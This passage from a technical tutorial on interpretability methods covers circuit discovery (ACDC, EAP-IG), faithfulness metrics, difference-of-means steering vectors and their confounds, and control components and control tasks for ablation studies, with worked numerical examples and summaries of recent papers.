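4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, leave the connection replaced. Otherwise, restore it.
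5. Repeat for the other connections, keeping the earlier replacements in place.

ACDC always removes a connection that carries the same information on both prompts, because its effect falls below the threshold, so ACDC misses whatever the control fails to vary. The result also depends on the order in which ACDC tests connections. Suppose A and B feed an OR gate, so that either is enough to produce the behaviour. If ACDC tests the connection from A first, it can remove it with little effect because B still works, but it must then keep the connection from B. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead. Both circuits are faithful, but each includes only one of the model's two routes.

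EAP-IG, which Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov introduced in 2024, avoids testing connections one by one. It builds on the approximation that multiplies the difference in activation between the two prompts by a gradient. But a gradient at a single point can be misleading. Suppose C's output is A + B, capped at 1. On the target prompt A + B is 2, so a small change in A doesn't change C's output, and the gradient is 0.

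EAP-IG moves the input vectors from the control to the target in small steps and averages the gradients:

score ≈ (*a(x)* − *a(x′)*) · (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *gₙ*) / *n*

If A and B rise together from 0 to 1, C rises until each reaches 0.5 and then stays at its maximum. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so with enough steps A and B each score about 0.5. An AND gate that outputs A + B − 1, or 0 if that is negative, would give the same scores. The method therefore finds both components in either gate, but its scores can't be used to tell the gates apart.

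A researcher then builds a circuit from the highest-scoring connections. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, note that scoring connections independently can select pieces that do not join up. On a copying task, their EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the larger models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. However, one variant of EAP-IG has the best average score on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery, so EAP-IG is not worse in general.

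### One circuit, several scores

In *Transformer circuit evaluation metrics are not robust* (2024), Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders showed that faithfulness scores depend heavily on how researchers carry out the ablation. They also warned that a good average score can hide failures on individual prompts.

More recent results illustrate both problems. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested several IOI circuits in GPT-2 small with three kinds of replacement and calculated a separate *m(∅)* for each. The table gives the faithfulness scores.

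| Circuit | Mean | Control activations | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit (26 heads) | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC (402 connections) | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |

The circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped by hand seems nearly complete under mean ablation, but loses over a third of the behaviour with control activations. It scores lower than the ACDC circuit with control activations and higher with optimal constants, so a researcher's conclusion about which circuit is better could depend on which ablation they report.

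Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the circuits make the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 prompts, so these errors hardly affect an average. Under mean ablation, Wang and colleagues' circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors and gave the right answer on the rest. The best automated circuit reproduced 41.7%, although all the circuits agreed with the model on at least 97.3% of the prompts the model got right.

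The gap may be partly because errors are often close decisions, which small differences can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, the gap remained for every IOI circuit in the table but narrowed on several other tasks. Not all circuits fail in this way. On a task about Python documentation, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers under mean ablation.

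The hand-mapped circuit was missing specific combinations of heads and positions. Zhang and colleagues added 63 such combinations and tested the expanded circuit on 26,000 new prompts, on which the model made 225 errors. The expanded circuit reproduced 75.1% of those errors, up from 14.2%, while its agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.34% to 98.93%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced a median of 29.3% of the errors.

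Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced it with information about a snack, the circuit gave the right name again on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. So the object can influence which name GPT-2 small predicts, even though the task does not depend on it. High faithfulness showed that Wang and colleagues' circuit can do the task, but not that it contains everything that determines the model's answers.

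### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task to test whether a model uses different mechanisms for different prompts when those prompts yield different circuits. Each prompt contains five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the sixth word. The control replaces the repeated words with random ones.

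The task stays the same however common the words are. The researchers grouped words into four sets by how often they occur in the models' training text, and added a fifth, mixed set. They ran ACDC three times per set, with new words each time, in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which produced 75 circuits.

At first the circuits seemed specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than circuits for common ones. In the largest model, only 15.4% of the connections found appeared for every set of words. Circuits from the same set also shared slightly more connections than circuits from different sets. In the largest model, the average overlap (shared connections divided by the total number of distinct connections in the two circuits) was 0.385 within a set and 0.366 between sets.

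Most of the difference between circuits for rare and common words also appears between two circuits for equally common words. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections recurred in all three runs for the same set, but those circuits worked almost equally well on one another's prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues then took the core of connections common to all five sets and added the connections they classed as specific to one set. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that set and 73.3 points on the others, while adding random connections raised it by 1.0 point. The gain on the other sets was 97% of the gain on that set in the largest model and 81% in the smallest.

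This test may be less demanding than it sounds. The gains match the entire gap between the core and the complete circuits, and elsewhere the paper attributes most of that gap to connections found for at least three sets. The added connections therefore probably included many that were not specific to one set, and their transfer is less surprising.

A positive control provides better evidence. The researchers trained small transformers to copy a word after one cue and give a memorised answer after another, then used ablation to confirm that the two rules relied on different components. In six models that passed this check, the same analysis found circuits for the two rules with an overlap of only 0.211, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect separate mechanisms when they are this distinct, but natural mechanisms may be less distinct.

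In a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, circuits again differed but transferred broadly. Rare words no longer tended to have larger circuits. The circuits in both tasks did not distinguish between token positions, so a model could still use the same connection at different positions for rare and common words.

A coarse evaluation can hide how incomplete a circuit is. A common test keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes at least one of them. For the core, this gave accuracy 22 percentage points higher in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest than keeping only the selected connections, so much of the accuracy on the coarser test depended on unselected connections.

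### A small advantage under three replacements

The connections transferred broadly but still helped their own set of words slightly more. This advantage was statistically significant in all five models when the rest of the model carried control activations. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the test with zero and mean ablation. The table gives the accuracy gains for the three largest models, in percentage points.

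| Model | Replacement | Gain on own set | Gain on other sets | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | Control activations | 45.0 | 43.4 | 1.6 |
| Pythia-410M | Zero | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Pythia-410M | Mean | 36.1 | 29.3 | 6.8 |
| Pythia-1B | Control activations | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.8 |
| Pythia-1B | Zero | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Pythia-1B | Mean | 42.7 | 35.8 | 6.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Control activations | 75.6 | 73.3 | 2.3 |
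| Pythia-1.4B | Zero | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Mean | 14.1 | 9.3 | 4.8 |

They conclude that the advantage probably comes from the control activations. The results with zeros support this only weakly, because adding the connections barely helped on any words, which left almost no room for an advantage. With means, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in these three models it was larger than before. A larger estimate that fails a significance test may just be noisier. Bayat Makou and colleagues similarly warn, about their agreement task, that significance under one replacement but not another does not show that the two give conflicting results.

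The evidence therefore suggests that rare and common words share most of the copying mechanism, but it does not show whether a small part of it is specialised.

### When the mechanisms may really differ

Other variations of a task produce clearer differences. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) compared variants that differed in complexity, grammar or subject matter. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each variant and tested it on another variant of the same task. Across four tasks and three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7.

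One task was to recall which object the prompt had placed in which box. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Rai and colleagues allowed for random variation in the test prompts, but not for variation between repeated circuit searches. Variation between searches could explain some of the narrow failures, but is much less likely to explain a fall of 0.66.

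Structural overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that transferred neither way.

A single circuit can also hide two mechanisms. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with questions about boxes, the circuit they found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. A circuit from addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and one from boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit was mostly a combination of these two, and only 2% of its connections were in neither.

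To avoid such mixtures, they propose scoring the connections for each prompt separately, grouping prompts with similar scores and finding a circuit for each group. This grouping separated the variants in all seven pairs that transferred in neither direction. For the other pairs, it was not consistently better than random grouping, so the groups are best treated as hypotheses.

### Interpreting a difference between circuits

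Comparing circuits from two sets of prompts requires repeating the search on each set and testing each circuit on the other set.

| Result | Reasonable interpretation |
|---|---|
| The circuits differ no more than repeated searches on the same prompts | The search method could account for the difference |
| They differ more than that, but each works on the other's prompts | The prompts affect which connections the search selects, but there is no evidence of different mechanisms |
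| Only one works on the other's prompts | One circuit may include more of a shared mechanism, or two mechanisms may partly overlap |
| Neither works on the other's prompts | The model may use different mechanisms |

Results are hardest to interpret when circuits transfer in only one direction. In the largest Pythia model, circuits for rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits for more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words contained most of the connections in the circuits for more common words. Comparing circuits of equal size would help test that explanation.

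Failure in both directions is stronger evidence, but it still depends on the replacement. A circuit might fail on new prompts because it lacks a connection that the original control had cancelled. Testing with a second replacement and a broader control would help rule this out.

When researchers find the same circuit twice, they may still not know how the model produces the behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work showing that an IOI head can keep its general role while carrying different signals for differently worded prompts. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to check every possible circuit. They found that many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations as a sequence of logical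 steps.

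## Directions extracted from contrasting prompts

A comparison between prompts can produce a vector as well as a circuit. This vector, the contrast direction, usually comes from activations in the residual stream at one layer and the last token:

*v* = mean of *h(x⁺)* − mean of *h(x⁻)*

Here *h(x)* is the activation on prompt *x*. The positive prompts *x⁺* show the property of interest, and the negative prompts *x⁻* do not. This difference of means is the most common way to calculate a contrast direction.

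### Four activations in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and a researcher wants to find a direction for politeness. The researcher writes a polite and a rude version of each of two messages.

| Message | Polite version | Rude version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) |
| Complaint | (6, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, −2) |
| Mean | (5, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 0) |

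Politeness raises the first number by 3 in both pairs. The second number rises in one pair and falls in the other, perhaps because only one of the polite versions is longer than its rude counterpart. These opposite changes cancel in the mean.

Activation addition, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes a direction from a single pair of prompts. With the request alone, it would give (3, 2), which includes the accidental change. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Nina Panickssery and colleagues introduced the same year, averages the differences over many pairs and would give (3, 0), without the accidental change.

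Representation engineering, a broader approach from Andy Zou and colleagues, can use the first principal component of the differences, which is the direction along which they spread out most. Measured from zero, the differences (3, 2) and (3, −2) spread out most along the first axis, so the component lies along their mean. But principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, which would leave (0, 2) and (0, −2) and make the component (0, 1), a direction unrelated to politeness. Reversing the sign of one difference before subtracting the mean avoids the problem here. The component's sign is also arbitrary, so the researcher needs labelled examples to tell which direction along it is polite.

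The table shows several ways a researcher can use the vector, with *v* = (3, 0) and the activation (4, 3) as an example. Here *v̂* is *v* scaled to length 1.

| Use | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add it (steering), with strength *α* = 0.5 | *h* + *αv* | (5.5, 3) |
| Project it out | *h* − (*h · v̂*)*v̂* | (0, 3) |
| Read it as a score | *h · v̂* | 4 |

Projecting out a direction is zero ablation along one axis, and it is open to the same objection, that 0 is an unfamiliar value. None of the four activations has a first number below 1. Setting that number to 2, the average for rude messages, would be closer to mean ablation. Reading the score changes nothing in the model, so, like a probe, it can't show whether the model uses the information.

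### What the subtraction keeps

If an activation is a sum of features, each with its own direction *u*, then

*v* = (change in average of feature 1)·*u₁* + (change in average of feature 2)·*u₂* + …

The vector includes every feature whose average differs between the two sets of prompts, whether or not the researcher wanted it. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026) note in *AutoLexSteer* that positive and negative prompts often also differ in length, syntax, vocabulary and answer format. A feature with the same average in both sets drops out, even if the model needs it for the behaviour, as happens when a control prompt is matched too closely.

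Suppose a researcher wants a direction for honesty, but the honest examples are longer and always end in "Yes", while the dishonest ones always end in "No".

| Feature | Average on honest examples | Average on dishonest examples | Entry in the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Length | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Ends in "Yes" | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The vector (3, 2, 6) has length 7. The "Yes" feature accounts for 36/49, or 73%, of its squared length, and honesty accounts for 18%. A short honest answer that ends in "No" has the activation (4, 3, 0) and a score of 18/7, or 2.6. A short dishonest answer that ends in "Yes" has the activation (1, 3, 6) and a score of 6.4, so the dishonest answer gets the higher honesty score. Adding the vector would also push the model twice as hard towards "Yes" as towards honesty. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, because averaging removes only accidental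 differences, and the difference in "Yes" is systematic.

Steering often changes more than the researcher intended. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, made difference-of-means vectors for 67 behaviours in three models and used another model to rate how steering each behaviour affected the others. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20–0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering along random directions changed the ratings by about 0.007 points.

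A single pattern, running from terse to elaborate answers, explained about 64% of the variation in these effects. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the effects, so length alone does not explain the pattern. The prompts may have caused part of this pattern, if the positive examples for many behaviours also called for fuller answers. But the model may also link the behaviours internally, in which case even perfectly matched prompts would produce side effects.

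### A vector that encodes an answer

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) reports a problem that closely resembles the "Yes" problem. Models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another ("entailment") or conflicts with it ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct almost always chose entailment, and it missed all 4,957 contradictions in the main test. It correctly accepted that if Alice is a friend of Bob, then Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also accepted that if Alice is married to Bob, then Alice is married to Alice.

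To fix this, they subtracted the model's mean activation on contradictions it got wrong from its mean on contradictions it got right with the help of few-shot prompting. Both sets contained contradictions, but the model answered "contradiction" in every success and "entailment" in every failure, so the difference between success and failure was also a difference between two answers. This will happen whenever a model's failures are concentrated in one class.

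When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector only on contradiction questions, accuracy rose to 100%. A model that always answered "contradiction" would also score 100%, so they added the vector on rules that the model already handled well and where the right answer was entailment. Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and 298 of the 500 answers became false contradictions. If the vector had improved the model's ability to identify relations, accuracy should have stayed high.

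Other tests also suggest that the vector mainly changes the answer. Adding a constant to the logit of the "contradiction" label gave the same accuracy as the vector on three other reasoning benchmarks. Adding the vector only at the answer token reproduced the full repair, while adding it only during the written reasoning repaired nothing. A vector from principal component analysis failed similarly, reducing accuracy on the familiar rules to 44.2%.

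Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength repaired the contradictions without damaging the other answers, but their table may contradict this. It lists 100% accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0, and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength used in the transfer test. The table's unsteered accuracy, 69.6%, covers both kinds of question together. If the other figures do too, steering at a lower strength fixed the failures without the damage. Yuan and Vlachos also did not measure the angle between the steering vector and the difference between the two labels' unembedding vectors, which would be the most direct test of their explanation.

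They propose several repairs but report no results for any of them:

- Balance the successes and failures so that each answer is equally common in both sets.
- Remove the part of the vector that points along the labels' unembedding directions.
- Swap the labels in some prompts, so that the same logic leads to a different answer word.

Balancing would be difficult for this model, because it almost never fails on entailments and needs help to succeed on contradictions. Removing the label directions would be easier, but could leave earlier steps that lead to the same answer. Renaming the labels to "Yes" and "No" or "A" and "B" did not fix the problem, because each success still ended in one answer and each failure in the other.

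Passing the transfer test would not prove a repair either, because a vector that had no effect on the familiar rules would pass whatever it did elsewhere.

### Changing only the negative prompts

A researcher can test how much a direction depends on the control by keeping the positive prompts and replacing the negative ones. Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026), in *CircuitSteer*, did this with Gemma-2-2B. Their method uses sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It links features in successive layers if they are active together and point in similar directions, then scores each link:

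score = share of positive prompts with the link − share of negative prompts with the link

The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring links and averages their features' directions to get a steering vector for each layer. It subtracts frequencies instead of activations, but it has the same weakness because any link that is more common in the positive set can score highly.

One task was to make the model's continuations less toxic. The other was to reduce sycophancy, here the tendency to choose the multiple-choice answer that matches a user's stated opinion. The table compares the results from each new set of negative prompts with those from the original set. Link overlap is calculated like the overlap between circuits in the previous section, and the last column shows the fall in the toxicity score or in the probability of the sycophantic answer.

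| Task | Negative prompts | Link overlap | Cosine similarity of vectors | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.167 |
| Toxicity | New sample of the same kind | 0.818 | 0.944 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity | Wikipedia text | 0.364 | 0.646 | 0.170 |
| Toxicity | Web pages | 0.071 | 0.601 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy | Original | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.070 |
| Sycophancy | New sample of the same kind | 0.200 | 0.446 | 0.014 |
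| Sycophancy | Wikipedia text | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Sycophancy | Web pages | 0.000 | 0.350 | 0.000 |

Even ordinary web pages gave a useful vector for toxicity. Both sets of text are continuous prose, but toxic prompts contain hostile language that most other text lacks, so many of the features that distinguish the two sets concern toxicity. The links changed more than the vector did because different links can involve features with similar directions. A cosine of 0.60 corresponds to an angle of 53 degrees, so the new vector also contained much that the original did not.

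Sycophancy prompts differ from ordinary text in more obvious ways, since each has a user's introduction, a question and lettered options. Suppose a link that detects lettered options appears in every sycophancy prompt, and a link that detects agreement with the user appears in 60% of them and 10% of the negative prompts. If the negative prompts are Wikipedia text, the first link scores 1.0 and the second 0.5, so format links like the first can fill the 30 places. If they are other multiple-choice questions, the first link's score drops to 0 while the second's stays at 0.5. Saadatinia and colleagues similarly explain that the score can't isolate sycophancy unless the negative prompts share the multiple-choice format.

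Matching the format was not enough, however. With a new sample of the same kind of negative prompts, the reduction in sycophancy fell from 0.070 to 0.014, although randomly reassigning examples within the original data gave an average reduction of 0.073. The experiment covers one model and two tasks, so it is better evidence that format matters than it is for any general rule about which behaviours need close controls.

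### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector from well-matched prompts may not be the only one that produces the behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can't single out one direction as the one responsible. For small changes, adding *αv* changes the logits by approximately

change in logits ≈ *αJv*

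where *J* is a matrix that describes how each logit responds to each number in the activation. If another vector *n* satisfies *Jn* = 0, then *J(v + n)* = *Jv*. Adding any multiple of *n* gives a different vector with the same effect.

In the two-dimensional politeness example, suppose the model's output depends only on the first number. Steering with (3, 0) and (3, 5) then has exactly the same effect. But the two vectors score activations differently, since the first ranks the activation (4, 3) above (1, 6) and the second ranks them the other way round. Two vectors can therefore steer equally well even if one is much worse at detecting politeness.

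The proof assumes that the model's functions are smooth enough for this approximation, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the trait, and that steering can affect the output. It also requires a direction *n* that *J* maps to zero. Such a direction may not exist, because a model's vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions in its activations. *J* also changes from prompt to prompt, so it would have to map *n* to zero on every prompt.

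Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They steered with *v*, then with *v* plus a random vector at right angles to it, and compared the outputs using trait classifiers. They measured the difference with Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores) and treated values below 0.2 as equivalent. Averaged over ten random vectors, *d* was below 0.2 for every trait in both models. Vectors from the difference of means and from principal component analysis also had similar effects (*d* no higher than about 0.25), although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

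This evidence has weaknesses. The paper describes the random vectors in the trait tests as having length 1, but its formula for *v* does not fix the length of *v*. If *v* was much longer, the random vectors may have been too small to matter. In a test on new kinds of prompts, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness even on the familiar prompts included for comparison. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers, but noise ordinarily lowers *d* by increasing the spread.

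The logits also suggest that the model responded to the added vectors. Steering Qwen for formality with *v* moved the logits by 43.7, and adding a random vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the addition moved them further than steering had. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that adding a random vector to *v* changed the logits less than replacing *v* with one did. In Qwen, the ratio was 0.67–0.73. But replacing *v* moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding to it does, so the ratio would be about 0.71 if the model responded equally to every direction.

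A change in behaviour still can't establish that *v* is the model's own direction for honesty, because a trait classifier can miss differences between vectors that are visible in the logits. The difference of means is a definite vector once the researcher has chosen the prompts, layer and position, but it remains uncertain whether the model uses that vector, or only part of it, to produce the trait.

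### Controls for a contrast direction

Each of these worries calls for a different check.

| Alternative explanation | Control | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The vector encodes an answer word | Balance the answers in both sets, and test on questions with the opposite answer | Accuracy on those questions stays high |
| The vector only raises one word's logit | Add a constant to that logit | The vector has effects that the constant does not |
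| Any disturbance of this size would change the behaviour | Add random vectors of the same length | They have much less effect |
| Many meaningful directions would change the behaviour | Add vectors of the same length from unrelated contrasts | They have less effect on this behaviour |
| The vector encodes the prompt format | Test on a format absent from the original prompts | The effect persists |

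In the honesty example, balancing the answers means that half of the honest examples and half of the dishonest ones end in "Yes", and the rest end in "No". The average of the "Yes" feature is then 3 in both sets, so its entry in the vector is 0. Matching the lengths makes another entry 0, which leaves (3, 0, 0). These controls remove only the confounds that the researcher has thought of, so it is also useful to test the vector on prompts in a new format.

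Control vectors need to be the same length as the original because a longer vector disturbs the model more. But a random vector is a weak control because it is nearly orthogonal to any chosen direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, its cosine with that direction is typically about 1/64, so a random vector of length 8 moves the activation by only about 0.125 along it. In Yuan and Vlachos's study, random vectors of equal length did not change the answers, which ruled out general disruption as the explanation for the original vector's effect, but not a preference for one label.

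Vectors from unrelated contrasts are a harder test, because they are more likely to affect the model's behaviour. If a researcher claims to have found a direction for honesty, vectors for formality and optimism are suitable controls. Side effects were common in Ong and colleagues' experiments, so some controls will probably affect honesty too, and the researcher should compare the honesty vector's effect with the whole range of control effects.

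Another option is to shuffle the positive and negative labels before calculating the vector. This normally cancels any real difference, but Yuan and Vlachos found that a shuffled vector still turned every answer into "contradiction". They attribute this to the near-perfect link between success and answer, but a thorough shuffle should break that link. The reason may be that they scaled vectors to a fixed length before adding them, which would make a small imbalance left by the shuffle as large as the original difference. Researchers should therefore repeat the shuffle many times and record the vector's length before scaling.

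### Matching prompts automatically

Writing balanced prompts by hand takes time, and it's easy to overlook an unintended difference between them. AutoLexSteer automates the task for pairs of related words. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", it uses a positive prompt in which the model has to guess a word from the clues "money, finance, teller, account". The negative prompt replaces the last two clues with "bonds, reserve". Both prompts have the same format and general subject, so these largely cancel in the extracted direction.

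GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, and four filters reduce these to about 130:

1. Remove lists that contain the answer, a near-synonym or a vague clue such as "thing", and pairs whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.
2. Ask GPT-4o to check that the clues fit the right words and that the lists are balanced.
3. Remove pairs if a probe can't tell the positive and negative lists apart from the model's activations.
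4. Remove near-duplicates.

The third filter ensures that there is a difference to extract, but it may not be the intended difference, because a probe could also succeed by detecting a confound.

Wang, Cowley and colleagues tested 15 target words in Llama-3.1-8B. The model completed sentences that suggested the target word, the related source word or something unrelated. GPT-4o rated each completion from 0 to 2 for how clearly it shifted to the target. As a control, they took the difference between the two words' input vectors and scaled it to the same length.

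| Word the sentence suggests | Clue-list vector | Input-vector control |
|---|---|---|
| Target, such as "bank" | 1.28 | 0.43 |
| Source, such as "treasury" | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| Unrelated | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The middle row is the most informative, because sentences in the first row already led the unsteered model to the target word most of the time. A score of 0.66 suggests a real but partial shift. Averaging the vectors for five source words raised the score for those words to 0.79. The averaged vector also scored 0.59 on held-out related words, so it did not depend entirely on the particular source words.

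The same format worked for behaviour in a preliminary experiment. The researchers contrasted clues for "refusal" with clues for "comply", "explain" and "roleplay", which they chose by hand, and tested the vector on open-ended requests. On harmful requests, the average refusal rating rose from 0.46 to 1.66, compared with 1.36 for a CAA vector from multiple-choice questions. On harmless requests, where the model should not refuse, it rose from 0.08 to 0.28, compared with 0.58 for CAA. A difference in strength alone would not explain both results, since a stronger vector should raise both ratings.

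Matching the clue lists does not remove the answer confound, because the researchers take the activation at the last token, when the model is about to output "bank" or "treasury". The vector may therefore encode the next word as well as its meaning. The low score on unrelated sentences is some evidence against a strong general preference for the target word, but a weaker preference might show only when the sentence already makes that word plausible. A test in another language could help separate the word from its meaning. If the vector encodes the meaning, adding it while the model processes a French sentence about savings should make "banque" more likely, whereas a preference for the English word would favour "bank".

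## Control components and control tasks

Random vectors help to show whether a steering effect depends on the chosen direction, and control components do the same for ablation. But even if ablating five chosen heads harms addition more than ablating five others, the chosen heads might help the model with every kind of text, not just addition. A researcher can check for this by testing the ablated model on control tasks.

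Suppose accuracy falls by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Ablated heads | Addition | Naming capitals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Five random heads | 8 | 6 | 2 |

The chosen heads damage addition five times as much as the random ones do, but they damage naming capitals nearly as much as addition. Only 10 − 2 = 8 points of the effect are specific to addition. These 8 points are the interaction in a factorial design whose factors are the choice of heads and the task.

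### Control tasks for probes

John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to deal with a related problem in probing. A probe that labels words as nouns or verbs might succeed because the model's activations represent parts of speech, or because the probe has memorised a label for each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, they gave every word a fixed random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The labels follow no rule, so a probe can do well only by memorising them. They defined

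selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a simpler one scores 95% and 70%. The simpler probe's selectivity, the gap between its two scores, is 25 points instead of 5, so its success is better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech. In ablation experiments, a control task measures how much removing a component harms performance on other tasks, rather than how much a probe can memorise.

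### Choosing control components

Control components can resemble the chosen set in several ways.

| Control | What it shares with the chosen set | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the model | Any damage would have this effect |
| Size-matched | The number of components | Larger sets do more damage |
| Layer-matched | The number of components in each layer | Damage to those layers does more harm |
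| Type-matched | The number of heads, MLP blocks or neurons | Some types of component do more harm when removed |

Most random controls are also size-matched, and a control can match layer and component type as well. Layer matters because a change in an early layer alters the input to everything after it. Component types can also differ greatly in their number of weights. In GPT-2 small, an MLP block has about 24 times as many weights as an attention head, so five random heads would be a poor control for five MLP blocks.

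Each requirement leaves fewer possible control sets. GPT-2 small has about 481 million possible sets of five heads. If three of the chosen heads are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in layer 11, only 10,164 sets match them by layer without reusing any of the chosen heads. For a larger chosen set, there may be no such control.

### Five heads for copying

Huang tested five heads with this arrangement. Each prompt has four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, such as "apple river chair moon. apple river chair", and the model should continue with the fourth. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in turn on 100 prompts and chose the five that most reduced the log-probability of the correct word. A head can rank highly on one set of prompts partly by chance, so Huang measured the effects again on 100 new prompts.

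For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads and 1,000 layer-matched sets. The effects are in nats, the units of natural logarithms.

| Heads | Average effect | Range covering the middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.412 | |
| Random | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Layer-matched | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

An effect of 0.412 nats multiplies the probability of the right word by about 0.66. Huang calculated the p-value as

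*p* = (*k* + 1) / (1,000 + 1)

where *k* is the number of control sets with an effect at least as large. No random set came close, so *k* was 0 and *p* was about 0.001, the lowest value this test can give.

This test is easy to pass. The heads had almost the same ranking on both sets of prompts (a rank correlation of 0.974), so the top five on one set were almost certain to beat five random heads on the other. The result shows that the heads weren't selected by luck, but heads could pass this test on any task where some heads consistently matter more than others.

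The effects are averages over separate ablations of single heads. Huang calculated the controls from the 144 effects already measured, so the 1,000 draws took little compute. But Huang never ablated five heads together, so heads that can substitute for one another would look unimportant in this test.

Comparisons with control heads also can't detect a faulty ablation. The code that Huang audited failed to ablate individual heads, and it would have failed in the same way on control heads. Huang moved the code's hook (an instruction that changes activations while the model runs) to a point where the heads' outputs are still separate, and added automatic tests to check that it zeroed only the requested head. On DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the two methods again disagreed completely about the top five heads.

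### Are the heads specific to copying?

Huang's control task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20. The last column below is the effect on copying minus the effect on arithmetic.

| Model | Heads | Copying | Arithmetic | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Chosen | 0.412 | 0.273 | 0.139 |
| GPT-2 small | Random | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| DistilGPT2 | Chosen | 0.586 | 0.094 | 0.492 |
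| DistilGPT2 | Random | 0.080 | 0.057 | 0.023 |

In GPT-2 small, 77 of the 1,000 random sets produced a difference at least as large as the chosen heads did, so *p* was 0.078. Huang then repeated the procedure once with 500 prompts per task, after committing to report the result whatever it was. The difference shrank to 0.056 and *p* rose to 0.274. The five heads matter for copying, but there is little evidence that their role is specific to it. In DistilGPT2, where the procedure selected a different set of heads, the effect was specific (*p* = 0.001).

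Arithmetic is an awkward control task for these models because neither ever gives the right sum. GPT-2 small could not add even before the ablation, so the effect of 0.273 nats is a fall in the probability of an answer that was already very unlikely. A task that the model can do would make a better control.

### Floor and ceiling effects

Huang used log-probability instead of accuracy, which was at its floor on arithmetic and near its ceiling on copying. A score can distort a test of specificity if it has no room to fall (a floor effect) or is so high that moderate damage doesn't change it (a ceiling effect).

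| Where the limit applies | How the component appears |
|---|---|
| The target task is near its ceiling | Unimportant, because the harm does not show |
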